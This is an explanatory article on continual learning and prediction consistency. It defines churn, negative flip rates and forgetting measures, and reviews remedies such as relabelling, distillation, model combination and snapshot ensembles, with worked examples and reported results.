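# Continual learning and prediction consistency: why updated models change their answers and how to keep them reliable

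## What changes when a model is updated, and how the change is measured

Continual learning means training a machine-learning model on data that arrives over time, to add new knowledge while keeping the old. This data, such as new photographs, customer records or repair reports, is called a data stream. When developers use it to modify or replace a model already in service, they produce a new version, and the change is called an update. The new version is usually more accurate on average, but it can get inputs wrong that the old version got right. Higher average accuracy does little to help people who relied on those correct answers.

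*Wisdom of the Ensemble* (Wang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car-safety system that correctly detects a distracted driver, is retrained overnight, and misses the same case the next day. Changed predictions that don't improve accuracy can also disrupt other software that engineers have built around the earlier model, as *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes.

### Classifiers and the two ways of updating them

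Most ways of measuring these changes come from work on classifiers, which are models that assign each input one label, or class, from a fixed list, such as "faulty" or "sound" for a machine part. The network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. For example, logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 become probabilities of about 66%, 24% and 10%. The classifier picks the class with the highest probability. A tiny shift in the probabilities can therefore change the answer when the top two classes are nearly tied, while even a large shift may not change it when one class is well ahead.

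Language models also compute logits, one for each possible next piece of text, but their written answers need a grading rule to be marked right or wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compare the chosen option in multiple-choice questions and the final number in mathematics problems with the correct answer, and run generated programs against tests. Once graded, the answers are counted in the same way as a classifier's predictions.

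Developers can update a model on a data stream either by retraining from scratch on all the data collected so far or by continuing to train the existing model on only the new data. The second option takes much less computation but risks catastrophic forgetting, a large loss of earlier abilities. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) reports that even continued training on old and new data together often gives disappointing results, and that companies tend to retrain from scratch periodically despite the computation required. Retraining from scratch protects average performance on the old data but does nothing to keep the new network's individual answers consistent with those of the network it replaces.

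### Four outcomes for one input

Suppose developers run both versions on the same 1,000 test inputs with known correct answers. Each input then falls into one of four cells.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 (right under both) | 40 (negative flips) | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 50 (positive flips) | 50 (wrong under both) | 100 |
| Total | 910 | 90 | 1,000 |

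Accuracy rises from 90% to 91% because the update corrects 50 wrong answers and makes 40 correct ones wrong. Very different updates could produce the same one-point gain, such as one that corrects 10 answers and breaks none, or one that corrects 100 and breaks 90.

The oldest measure of such changes in this literature is churn, the share of inputs on which the two versions give different answers. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard et al., 2016) defined it for successive versions of a classifier. Suppose exactly one version is right on 90 of 1,000 inputs, and both are wrong on another 50. If there are only two classes, two wrong answers must be the same, so churn is 9% and consistency, the share of inputs with the same answer, is 91%. With more classes, the versions may also give different wrong answers on some or all of the 50, so churn can reach 14%.

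Counts of flips leave out inputs that both versions get wrong in different ways. *MUSCLE* (2024) gives the example of an input whose correct class is C, which the old version labels A and the new version labels B. It argues that if the new version can't improve on the old answer, it should at least keep the one users expect. Churn does include these cases, and developers can compute it on unlabelled inputs, but it counts a correction the same as a new error.

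Wang and colleagues defined correct-consistency as the share of inputs that both versions get right, which is 86% in the example. Unlike consistency, it excludes inputs on which both versions make the same mistake.

The negative flip rate (NFR) counts only losses, and researchers divide them by one of two totals. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) divides by all inputs, which gives 40 out of 1,000, or 4%. Sheng and Lu divide by the inputs that the old version got right, which gives 40 out of 900, or 4.4%. The two rates are close here because the old version got most inputs right. If it had been right on only 500 of the 1,000 inputs, 40 negative flips would give 4% by the first definition and 8% by the second, so readers need to know the denominator to interpret a reported NFR.

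*An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (2020) reports both the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version keeps and the share of the new version's errors that the old version also made. In the example, the first is 95.6%, the complement of the 4.4%. The second is 50 out of 90, so 44% of the new version's errors are new to its users. Reporting both is useful because a nearly perfect new version will keep almost all the old correct answers even if every error it still makes is new.

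Yan and colleagues also define a relative NFR, for comparing models with different error rates. It is the NFR divided by the product of the old version's accuracy and the new version's error rate. That product is the expected NFR if the two versions' errors were independent. In the example, it is 0.90 × 0.09, or 8.1%. The observed NFR is 4%, so the relative NFR is about 0.5.

### Bounds from accuracy

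The accuracies of the two versions limit how much their answers can differ. If the old version's accuracy is a and the new one's is b, churn is at most the sum of their error rates, (1 − a) + (1 − b), because two versions can give different answers only where at least one of them is wrong. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues, 2021) proves this bound. Churn is also at least as large as the change in accuracy. In the example, where accuracy rises from 90% to 91%, churn must be between 1% and 19% (10% + 9%). Cormier and colleagues used the same two accuracies to show how wide this range is.

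Correct-consistency has a floor and a ceiling, which Wang and colleagues state as a theorem:

max(a + b − 1, 0) ≤ correct-consistency ≤ min(a, b)

The two versions can't both be right more often than the less accurate one is, so correct-consistency is at most 90%. It is lowest when the two sets of errors never overlap. The errors then cover 19% of the inputs, and both versions are right on the other 81%. The observed 86% is near the middle of this range. NFR over all inputs is a minus correct-consistency, and *Distributionally Robust Group Backwards Compatibility* (Bertran, Martinez and colleagues, 2021) gives its maximum as min(a, 1 − b), which is 9% here.

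For very accurate models, these bounds are narrow. Two versions that are each right 99.5% of the time agree on at least 99% of inputs, so raising accuracy is one way to limit inconsistency. But a system that handles ten million inputs a day could still change up to 100,000 answers, and up to 50,000 of those changes could be negative flips.

The bounds also hold only for the mix of inputs used to measure the accuracies. Bertran and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and its accuracy across groups of people ranged from 37% to 99%. If a group's accuracy is 37% both before and after an update, the lower bound on correct-consistency for that group is zero.

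At middling accuracy, the limits are loose even for the whole population. Two versions that are each 70% accurate may both be right on anywhere from 40% to 70% of inputs. A high error rate doesn't imply high churn either, so developers who want to know the churn have to measure it. Bhojanapalli and colleagues point out that a training procedure with no randomness, run twice on the same data, yields zero churn however bad the resulting model is.

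### Average forgetting, stability and plasticity

Research on continual learning developed around a different measure. The usual experiment trains one network on a sequence of tasks and retests it on earlier tasks during training. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania et al., 2018) defines the forgetting of a task as the network's best accuracy on it at any earlier stage minus its current accuracy. Average forgetting is the mean over all earlier tasks. If accuracy on task 1 is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 after each of four successive tasks, forgetting of task 1 is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) instead uses backward transfer, which is current accuracy minus accuracy immediately after learning the task. In the same example, backward transfer is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, and the temporary rise to 0.8 does not affect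 it.

If the 1,000 inputs in the example are the test set of a single earlier task, the best past accuracy is 0.90 and the present accuracy is 0.91. Forgetting by Chaudhry's formula is therefore −0.01, which counts as an improvement. *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* (2026) uses a version of forgetting that cannot fall below zero, so its result is 0. Backward transfer is +0.01. The network has lost 40 correct answers, but all three values would be the same if it had reached 0.91 without losing any.

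Average accuracy is a reasonable summary if test items are interchangeable, like photographs of cats in a test of cat recognition. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that items of knowledge are not interchangeable, because knowing one American president does not make up for forgetting another. They therefore count forgetting item by item, so their raw measure is identical to the NFR over all inputs.

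Harmon and colleagues also correct the forgetting measure for lucky guesses. If the 1,000 inputs were four-option questions, a blind guess would be wrong three times out of four, so the old version's 100 errors imply about 33 lucky guesses among its 900 correct answers. They multiply this 3.3% by the new version's 9% error rate and subtract the product, which lowers forgetting from 4% to 3.7%. This correction is probably too small, because it assumes that a lucky guess is no more likely than any other correct answer to turn wrong later. If the new version also has to guess on those 33 questions, it will miss about 25 of them, and more than half of the 40 lost answers would then have been lucky guesses by the old version.

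A developer who ships a copy of the old model avoids forgetting and negative flips but gets no improvement. Stability (keeping old knowledge) and plasticity (acquiring new knowledge) compete during an update. An average over tasks can completely hide the balance between them. In an example from van de Ven and colleagues, a network that scores 0% on an old task and 100% on a new one has the same average as a network with the scores reversed.

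Researchers therefore measure both stability and plasticity. *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (2023) lists forgetting and backward transfer as measures of stability. For plasticity, it lists forward transfer, which is the effect of earlier tasks on learning a new one, and intransigence. To measure intransigence, Chaudhry and colleagues train a reference model on all the data at once and subtract the updated network's accuracy on the newest task from the reference model's. Constraining a network more tightly to what it learned before reduces forgetting but increases intransigence. Chaudhry and colleagues do not treat this trade-off as inevitable. They suspect that where it is steep, the network has run out of capacity or the training method uses its capacity badly.

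### Why answers change

New data is the obvious cause of changed predictions, and it affects many inputs that don't resemble the new examples. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) trained ten small networks for each of nine chemistry datasets, each on a random resample of the same training set, and compared every pair. The accuracy of two such networks differed by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but they predicted different classes for 8.0% to 21.8% of test molecules.

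The paired networks differed in both their random seeds and their training data, but the data seem to have mattered more. Techniques that average over the randomness of training while holding the data fixed changed churn by −22.3% to +12.5%. Averaging networks trained on different resamples cut churn by 40% to 54% on every dataset. The datasets were small, with 304 to 4,658 training examples, and two resamples shared only about 40% of the examples. A routine update that keeps all the old data and adds a little should cause less churn.

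Randomness in training changes answers even when the data stay the same. Training starts from random weights and visits the examples in random order. Bhojanapalli and colleagues repeatedly trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and reached nearly the same accuracy each time, about 91.7%. Churn between runs was 8.0%. Starting every run from the same weights reduced it to 5.7%, while fixing only the order of the examples reduced it only to 7.9%. With both fixed, churn was zero on ordinary processors but 3.7% on graphics processors, which most developers use, because graphics processors do not carry out arithmetic in exactly the same way each time.

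What a model learns also depends on where training starts and the order in which the data arrive. A network trained on one task and then another can lose the first, yet the same network learns both when the examples are mixed, so the loss isn't due to a lack of capacity. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) considers classifiers that developers make by fine-tuning, which is further training of a general model for a particular job. When more data arrive, the straightforward update starts over from the general model and fine-tunes it on the old and new data together. This improves accuracy, but the negative flip rate is high.

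A model's answers can also change for two reasons outside the training procedure. The correct answer may have changed, which is called concept drift, and the update is then meant to change the model's answer. The operator of a hosted model may also alter the instructions, filters or software around it.

### Distillation and KL divergence

Many remedies train the new model to stay close to the old one. The most common is distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's outputs. In an update, the new model learns from both the correct labels and the old model's probabilities, which carry more information than the old model's answer alone because they also show how close the second most likely answer was. Van de Ven and colleagues class distillation among methods that constrain what a network computes, rather than those that constrain its weights.

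Distillation usually measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are with KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. This is the sum over all classes of p × log(p/q), where p is one model's probability for the class and q is the other's. The sum is zero if the two models agree exactly, and it grows quickly where q is small and p is large. For example, if the old version gives two classes 90% and 10% and the new version gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence from old to new is about 0.23, using natural logarithms. The divergence depends on the direction, and from new to old it is about 0.31.

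In that case both versions still choose the same class, and churn is zero. A move from 51–49 to 49–51 changes the answer, even though the divergence is less than 0.001. Keeping KL divergence low therefore tends to keep answers stable but doesn't guarantee that any particular answer will stay the same. Developers add the divergence to the ordinary training error with a weight they choose, and a larger weight makes the model more stable but less plastic. Yan and colleagues also object that plain distillation pulls the new model towards the old one's mistakes as well as its correct answers, so it can suppress positive flips along with negative ones.

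## Google's retrained classifiers: keeping a new version close to the old one

In 2016 three Google researchers and Quentin Cormier, of ENS Lyon in France, gave churn its name and its first formal treatment. Bhojanapalli and colleagues note that Madani and colleagues had used the same quantity in 2004 under the name "disagreement". Cormier and colleagues considered how commercial classifiers are usually developed. A company launches a classifier, gathers more data, adds features (the measured properties that describe each input), retrains it and launches it again. Some of the changed answers are improvements, but many cancel out, with a new error for each new correction. These needless changes disorient users, disrupt software that relies on the classifier's output, and make it harder to prove that the new version is better.

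### How many labels it takes to verify an update

The obvious way to compare two versions of a classifier is to count each one's correct answers on a fixed set of labelled inputs. Cormier and colleagues see three problems with this. Developers who try many changes on the same set will eventually find one that looks good by chance. The inputs the classifier receives in use may drift from those in the set. Most importantly, a small change may affect very few of the test inputs. Suppose developers make a text-matching feature recognise more synonyms, which alters 0.1% of the answers. A test set of 10,000 then contains only 10 differences, and the new version must be right on at least 9 of them for the improvement to be significant at the usual 5% level.

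Practitioners therefore often run both versions on a large pool of unlabelled inputs, perhaps a billion, and label only a sample of those on which the answers differ. With two classes, exactly one version is right on each of these inputs, so each counts as a win or a loss for the new version. If the two versions were equally good, wins and losses would be equally likely. To rule that out, the new version needs at least 59 wins in 100 labelled differences, or 527 in 1,000.

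The update that raises accuracy from 90% to 91% could have churn anywhere from 1% to 19%. At 1%, every difference is a win, and 10 labels are enough. At 19%, the new version corrects 10% of inputs and breaks 9%, so each difference has only a 10 in 19 chance of being a win. Cormier and colleagues estimate that developers would have to label almost 1,000 differences. That estimate is optimistic, because 1,000 differences would contain about 526 wins on average, and the test would succeed only about half the time. A 95% chance of success requires about 3,900 labels.

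The same reasoning works for any update to a two-class classifier. Wins minus losses equal the accuracy gain, and wins plus losses equal churn, so the share of wins among the differences is 1/2 + gain/(2 × churn). When churn is much larger than the gain, the number of labels needed grows with the square of churn/gain, so halving churn while keeping the whole gain cuts that number to about a quarter. Needing fewer labels saves money because companies often pay people to judge which version was right wherever the two disagree in a live trial, as Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*.

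### Relabelling the training data

The main remedy that Cormier and colleagues propose is an operator called "regress to corrected prediction", or RCP. It changes the training labels before the new version learns from them. The two classes are −1 and +1, and the old version gives each input x a number f(x). The sign of f(x) is the old version's answer, and its size reflects how confident the answer is. For an example whose correct label is y, the new label is

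- α f(x) + (1 − α) y, if the old version was right
- ε y, if the old version was wrong

where developers choose α and ε between 0 and 1. They then train a regression model, which predicts numbers instead of classes, on the new labels.

When α = ε = 0.5 and an example's correct label is +1, an old output of 0.9 gives a new label of 0.95. An old output of 0.2 gives a new label of 0.6, so the new version also learns to be less confident. An old output of −0.7 is wrong, and the new label is 0.5, which still favors the right answer but less strongly than a label of 1 would.

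A larger α keeps the new version closer to the old one, which lowers churn but also makes the new version less responsive to useful changes. A smaller ε weakens the corrections, which tends to reduce both churn and the accuracy gain. Setting α to 0 and ε to 1 gives ordinary training.

### Preparing the first version for later updates

RCP pulls the second version towards whatever the first one learned. Cormier and colleagues therefore also train the first version to withstand the changes they expect. If developers think the next update will add 5% more data and one new feature, they can imitate it by taking a random 95% of their current examples and dropping a random feature. They repeat this many times, each time training a new model and using RCP to pull it towards the previous one. The models form a Markov chain, a sequence in which each step depends only on the one before.

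In the experiments, the chain had 30 steps, and each step trained a model on a random 80% of the examples with 3 to 7 features dropped. The first released version then learned from the full data, with RCP pulling it towards the thirtieth model. RCP then pulled the second version towards the first in the same way. Developers run the chain only once, before the first launch.

A theorem supports the general idea of stable training. If replacing one training example can change a model's output only slightly, the theorem sets an upper limit on the expected churn between two models trained on separate samples from the same source. For methods such as support vector machines, the limit falls with the square root of the number of examples, so four times the data halves it. The theorem uses a smoothed form of churn, which also counts shifts in confidence near the boundary between the classes. It assumes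 that the order of the examples doesn't matter and that no features disappear.

Conference reviewers of the paper by Cormier and colleagues were less convinced by the chain. One noted that the paper does not prove when the chain settles, and that a single RCP step might be enough. Others objected to training 30 or 40 models, or pointed out that the chain keeps the amount of data constant while real datasets grow.

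Later researchers have found other ways to prepare for an update. In *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024), Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues estimate churn in advance by examining the many nearly optimal models that could replace the current one. Prastalo and Jablonka train two networks together on different resamples of the data, penalise them for disagreeing and average their predictions. On one of their chemistry datasets, this cut churn between retrainings from 16.1% to 5.7%.

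### Results on three datasets

Cormier and colleagues tested RCP and the chain on three public datasets. The tasks were to decide whether two listings describe the same place (Nomao), whether a news article will be popular (News Popularity) and whether a topic will attract attention on Twitter (Twitter Buzz). The second version always had 25% more examples and 3 to 7 more features than the first. They ran three learning algorithms on each dataset and set both α and ε to 0.5 throughout.

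In the table, the churn ratio is churn with the remedy divided by churn without it. The win-loss ratio is wins per loss among the predictions that differ. Cells with three values show results for no remedy, RCP alone, and RCP with the chain, in that order.

| Dataset and algorithm | Churn ratio (RCP / chain) | Win-loss ratio | New version's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomao, ridge regression | 0.54 / 0.54 | 1.24 / 1.40 / 1.31 | 93.4 / 93.4 / 93.4 |
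| Nomao, random forest | 0.83 / 0.83 | 1.02 / 1.13 / 1.09 | 94.8 / 95.0 / 95.0 |
| Nomao, support vector machine | 0.75 / 0.69 | 1.70 / 2.51 / 2.32 | 95.1 / 95.2 / 95.3 |
| News, ridge regression | 0.75 / 0.78 | 0.95 / 0.94 / 1.04 | 65.0 / 65.0 / 65.1 |
| News, random forest | 0.69 / 0.67 | 1.07 / 1.02 / 1.10 | 65.1 / 64.7 / 64.8 |
| News, support vector machine | 0.77 / 0.86 | 1.17 / 1.26 / 1.24 | 65.4 / 65.4 / 65.4 |
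| Twitter, ridge regression | 0.85 / 0.65 | 1.71 / 3.54 / 1.53 | 89.9 / 90.0 / 90.2 |
| Twitter, random forest | 0.86 / 0.77 | 1.35 / 1.15 / 1.15 | 96.4 / 96.3 / 96.3 |
| Twitter, support vector machine | 0.70 / 0.70 | 1.35 / 1.77 / 1.55 | 96.1 / 96.1 / 96.2 |

RCP alone lowered churn in all nine cases, by 25% on average, and accuracy barely changed in most of them. With the support vector machine on Twitter Buzz, churn fell by 30%, and the chance that labelling 100 examples on which the old and new versions disagreed would prove the new one better rose from 42% to 87%.

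Lower churn did not always make an update easier to verify, though. RCP raised the win-loss ratio in only six of the nine cases. For the random forest on Twitter Buzz, it lowered the chance of proving the improvement from 42% to 16%. The forest's accuracy rose by 0.2 points without RCP but only 0.1 with it, so RCP prevented wins as well as losses.

The chain added little benefit for the extra computation it required. It lowered churn by 28% on average, against 25% for RCP alone, but RCP alone gave the higher win-loss ratio in six cases. Cormier and colleagues write that the chain raised the first version's accuracy by 2.3% with ridge regression on Twitter Buzz, but their table shows a rise from 89.7% to 90.1%.

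### Distillation as a limit on churn

RCP resembles distillation, except that it doesn't use the old version's output where that version was wrong. Jiang and colleagues, also at Google, asked how to train the most accurate new version whose churn stays below a fixed limit. The number of changed answers is awkward to use in training because it jumps whenever an answer flips, so they limited the average divergence between the two versions' probabilities.

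A standard way to solve such a problem is to put a price on divergence and minimise the training error plus the price times the divergence. With the usual error measure for classifiers and KL divergence, this sum has a simple form. Apart from a constant, it is proportional to the error measured against a blended label:

λ × recorded label + (1 − λ) × old version's probabilities

Here λ, the weight on the recorded label, is 1/(1 + penalty), so a higher penalty for diverging from the old version gives that version's predictions more weight. Training on these blended labels is distillation. Suppose the old version gives two classes 70% and 30%, and the recorded label is the second class. With λ at 0.5, the new version trains towards 35% and 65%. A tighter limit on divergence requires a smaller λ. Developers can try several values and keep the most accurate model that meets their limit.

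The formal guarantee assumes that averaging the outputs of any two models in the chosen family gives another model in the family, which isn't true of neural networks of a fixed size. The guarantee also covers divergence rather than the number of changed answers, so much of the evidence for the method comes from experiments. In the main ones, Jiang and colleagues trained an old version on 1,000 examples and a new one on those plus 1,000 more, and averaged the results over 100 runs. They compared the lowest churn each method reached while staying at least as accurate as plain retraining from scratch.

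On the CIFAR-10 images, churn was 52.0% with plain retraining, 45.8% with a version of RCP adapted to many classes, and 29.1% with distillation. Churn was so high because 1,000 images are very few for this task. Distillation also had the lowest churn on all 12 tabular datasets, while the adapted RCP did worse than plain retraining on four.

Jiang and colleagues explain the gap with an ideal case in which the old version's probabilities are exactly right. Distillation then reproduces them, but RCP can distort them. If the true probabilities are 60% and 40%, and α and ε are both 1, the adapted RCP trains the new version to give 36% and 64%, which reverses the answer. But their formula gives no distortion when ε equals 1 − α, which is true when both are 0.5, the values Cormier and colleagues used. The comparison included those values too, so this argument can't be the whole explanation.

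### Copied mistakes and slower learning

The objection that a new version copies the old one's mistakes hardly applies to RCP, because its labels always point to the recorded answer. With distillation, the risk depends on λ. At 0.5 or more, the recorded answer gets at least half of the blended label. At 0.3, if the old version gave 90% probability to a wrong answer, that answer gets 63% of the label, so the new version learns the mistake.

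Jiang and colleagues tested whether removing the old version's mistakes from training would help. On two datasets, they replaced the blended labels with the recorded ones for a growing share of the examples that the old version had got wrong. Churn at matched accuracy rose steadily. This is good evidence that copying some mistakes reduces overall accuracy only slightly. But churn falls whenever the new version repeats an old error, so the result doesn't show that users are better off. Yan and colleagues, who count only lost correct answers, instead give extra weight to examples that the old version got right.

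Keeping a new version close to the old one could also limit what it learns. Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg raise this concern about distillation in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023), but on all 13 datasets they tested, distilled models were slightly more accurate than models retrained from scratch. They had chosen the strength of distillation to avoid losing accuracy. Moderate distillation therefore seems harmless when the new data resemble the old, but accuracy falls when developers reduce churn further.

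The worry is more serious when an update adds classes that the old version was not trained on. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) studied this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Without any remedy, the new version had an error rate of 32.9% and a negative flip rate of 9.2% on the old classes. Training it to match the old version's logits, with the emphasis on correct answers, lowered negative flips to 7.6% but raised the error rate to 34.7%. Matching probabilities instead kept the error rate at 32.7%, with 8.1% negative flips.

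Ricci and colleagues then added a second teacher, a model trained independently on all the classes, to guide learning of the new ones. They also adjusted the training to protect the old classes. Negative flips fell to 6.1%, with an error rate of 32.8%. The method requires training an extra model at each update.

### Keeping both versions

Adam and colleagues propose letting the new version learn freely while keeping the old one in use. Their method, Accumulated Model Combination (AMC), runs both on every input and, in its simplest form, uses the more confident version's answer. That answer is right whenever both versions are right, so the combination can't lose a correct old answer that the new version alone would have kept. If both versions' confidence is accurate, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, the combination is also at least as accurate as the new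 version.

Confidence is a limited guide to which network is right. If one is 51% confident and the other 50%, choosing the more confident one is close to tossing a coin. Adam and colleagues corrected the overconfidence of their CIFAR-10 networks, but this didn't reduce negative flips. Both networks had been overconfident in a similar way, so the correction rarely changed which was more confident.

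A stricter rule worked better. It accepts the new answer only if the new version is more confident than the old one both at the end of training and on average during training. On CIFAR-10, retraining from scratch gave 6.4% negative flips and 82.4% accuracy, distillation gave 4.4% and 83.4%, and this rule gave 2.0% and 83.9%. Another variant trains a small network to combine the two versions' outputs while staying close to the old version's. It cut negative flips to 0.6%, but its accuracy was only 82.5%. Combining the outputs with logistic regression, without trying to stay close to the old version's, gave 2.6% negative flips and 84.8% accuracy. Adam and colleagues write that AMC bypasses the trade-off between stability and plasticity, but these figures show that developers still have to choose between fewer negative flips and higher accuracy.

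AMC works with a classifier that is already in service, but it doubles the computation for every answer. The experiments also cover only one update. By a second update, the system users know would already combine two models, so developers would have to keep three to preserve it exactly. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) instead uses a single model that either answers or abstains, with a threshold set to limit how many originally correct answers it withholds.

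## Classifiers retrained on a growing data stream: agreement through ensembles

Running the old version beside the new one preserves answers through a single update, but it requires developers to keep the old model. Wang and colleagues, at the University of Virginia and Hitachi America, proposed making every version an ensemble instead. An ensemble runs several models on the same input and combines their predictions, usually by averaging their probabilities. Developers train each new ensemble without using the previous one.

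Wang and colleagues studied classifiers that developers retrain from scratch as the dataset grows. The second training set, D2, includes all of the first, D1, and D3 includes all of D2. They consider a lost correct answer, such as the car-safety system's missed driver, worse than an error that both versions make, because it damages trust the system had earned. In their medical example, a system correctly advises a COVID-19 patient to isolate, then withdraws the advice after retraining.

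### Why an average moves less than its members

A classifier's probabilities for one input can be treated as a point in space, and an update moves the point. The main theorem of Wang and colleagues is that the ensemble's point moves no further than its members' points move on average. Suppose there are m members, and member j's probabilities are s_j before the update and s′_j after it. Then

‖(1/m) Σ (s′_j − s_j)‖ ≤ (1/m) Σ ‖s′_j − s_j‖

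The left side is the distance the average moves, and the right side is the average distance the members move. The proof is one application of the triangle inequality, by which a walk of several steps ends no further from its start than the total length of the steps.

Suppose two members of an ensemble estimate the probability that a driver is distracted. After retraining, one estimate goes from 0.9 to 0.4 and the other from 0.3 to 0.7. Both cross 0.5, so each member changes its answer. But the changes are in opposite directions and mostly cancel, so the average only falls from 0.6 to 0.55 and the ensemble still answers "distracted". If the new data had pushed both estimates the same way, the changes would not have cancelled. Averaging therefore suppresses accidental changes more than changes that the data support.

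The theorem limits only distance, so an average can still fall from 0.51 to 0.49 and change the ensemble's answer. This can happen even if no member changes its answer, for example if one goes from 0.90 to 0.88 and the other from 0.12 to 0.10. Wang and colleagues write that an ensemble is at least as consistent as its members are on average. This is true when consistency is measured as distance but, as in the example, can be false when it is measured as the share of unchanged answers.

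Bhojanapalli and colleagues proved that an answer can change only if the total shift in the probabilities exceeds the smaller of the two versions' margins, where the margin is the gap between the top two classes. If the probability of one of two classes falls from 0.6 to 0.55, the other rises by 0.05, for a total shift of 0.1. The smaller margin is also 0.1, so the answer cannot flip. If the probability falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the total shift is 0.04 and both margins are 0.02, so the answer can flip. Reducing the shift therefore protects answers with large margins but does little for near ties.

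The theorem also compares the ensemble with its average member, not its best one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that averaging a very stable model with an unstable one can give a result less stable than the stable model alone.

For correct-consistency, they argue that adding a member at least as accurate as the average of the others will probably help. But the probability they guarantee is tiny, because one of its factors is the product, over every test input, of the ensemble's probability for the correct class. With 4,500 inputs and a probability of 90% on each, that product is about 10⁻²⁰⁶. The evidence for this claim therefore comes from experiments.

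### Twenty members from a few training runs

The direct way to build an ensemble of 20 networks is to train each one separately, from different random weights and with the examples in a different order. This takes 20 times as much computation as training one network. Snapshot ensembles need less because they take several members from one run. Training starts with large adjustments to the weights, shrinks them until the network settles on a solution, and then makes them large again so that it moves on to another. Developers save a copy, or snapshot, each time the network settles.

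Snapshots from a single run share a starting point and a dataset, so they tend to resemble one another. The dynamic snapshot ensemble (DynSnap) of Wang and colleagues adds restarts and a quality check:

1. Train a network and save ten snapshots.
2. Measure each snapshot's accuracy on validation examples, which the training did not use.
3. Keep the snapshots whose accuracy is at least (1 − β) × the best + β × the worst.
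4. Restart with new random weights and a new split between training and validation examples, and repeat until there are 20 members.

If the best snapshot scores 88%, the worst 80% and β is 0.25, the threshold is 86%. By default, DynSnap sets β so that the threshold equals the run's mean accuracy.

Wang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes) and Yahoo! Answers (questions sorted into ten topics). For CIFAR-10, the three training sets had about 24,400, 30,500 and 32,500 images. The consistency measures in the table are averages over the three pairs of versions, and the other measures are averages over the three versions. The amount of training is shown relative to one network.

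| Dataset and method | Accuracy (%) | Consistency (%) | Correct-consistency (%) | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, single network | 85.8 | 85.4 | 79.9 | 1× |
| CIFAR-10, 20 separate networks | 89.1 | 92.8 | 86.1 | 20× |
| CIFAR-10, snapshots from one run | 87.7 | 89.9 | 83.5 | 2× |
| CIFAR-10, DynSnap | 88.5 | 93.0 | 85.6 | 3× |
| CIFAR-100, single network | 67.6 | 67.2 | 57.8 | 1× |
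| CIFAR-100, 20 separate networks | 75.6 | 85.7 | 71.3 | 20× |
| CIFAR-100, snapshots from one run | 73.0 | 76.9 | 66.1 | 2× |
| CIFAR-100, DynSnap | 75.6 | 85.7 | 71.4 | 4× |
| Yahoo! Answers, single network | 63.7 | 88.5 | 60.4 | 1× |
| Yahoo! Answers, 20 separate networks | 65.6 | 92.8 | 62.7 | 20× |
| Yahoo! Answers, snapshots from one run | 64.4 | 91.9 | 61.8 | 2× |
| Yahoo! Answers, DynSnap | 65.0 | 92.9 | 62.7 | 5.3× |

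DynSnap nearly matched 20 separately trained networks on every measure, with about a seventh to a quarter of the training. Some of the gain in correct-consistency reflects higher accuracy, but the ensembles also lost fewer correct answers. When the CIFAR-100 data grew from D1 to D2, the single network corrected 11.2% of answers and lost 8.8%, while DynSnap corrected 5.7% and lost 3.4%. Both gained 2.4 percentage points in accuracy, but DynSnap made fewer than half as many of these changes.

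Averaging predictions from one trained network did not improve consistency. Wang and colleagues tried this with Monte Carlo dropout, making 20 predictions with some of the network's units randomly switched off each time. Consistency was about the same as the single network's on both image datasets and fell to 85.0% on Yahoo! Answers. All 20 predictions depend on the same training run, so averaging them cannot remove the effects of randomness in that run.

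The table also omits the computation needed to run each model. A 20-member ensemble runs 20 networks for every answer, which may be too slow or expensive for a system inside a car. Co-distillation, which Bhojanapalli and colleagues adapted to reduce churn, avoids this by training two networks at once, penalising them for giving different probabilities, and keeping only one. On CIFAR-100, it cut churn between independent training runs from 26.8% to 17.7% and raised accuracy from 73.3% to 76.6%. Training took twice as much computation, but the finished model was no slower.

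### How much changes without any new data

That baseline of 26.8% is the churn between networks trained on identical data. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, single networks of the same design changed about 33% of their CIFAR-100 answers between versions. The comparison suggests that much of the churn in an ordinary update comes from retraining itself, but subtracting one figure from the other would be misleading because the experiments used different training sets and settings.

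On ImageNet, Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured 15.2% churn between runs that were each about 76% accurate. Disagreement was far more common on images that a network got wrong (44.8%) than on those it got right (5.9%). Still, replacing one of these networks with another would make about one in 17 correct answers wrong, even with no new data.

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated the sources of this randomness. They trained pools of 100 networks, and within each pool they varied only the starting weights, the order of the data or the units that dropout switched off. Varying the starting weights often produced the most disagreement among the accurate networks, in line with the CIFAR-10 results of Bhojanapalli and colleagues.

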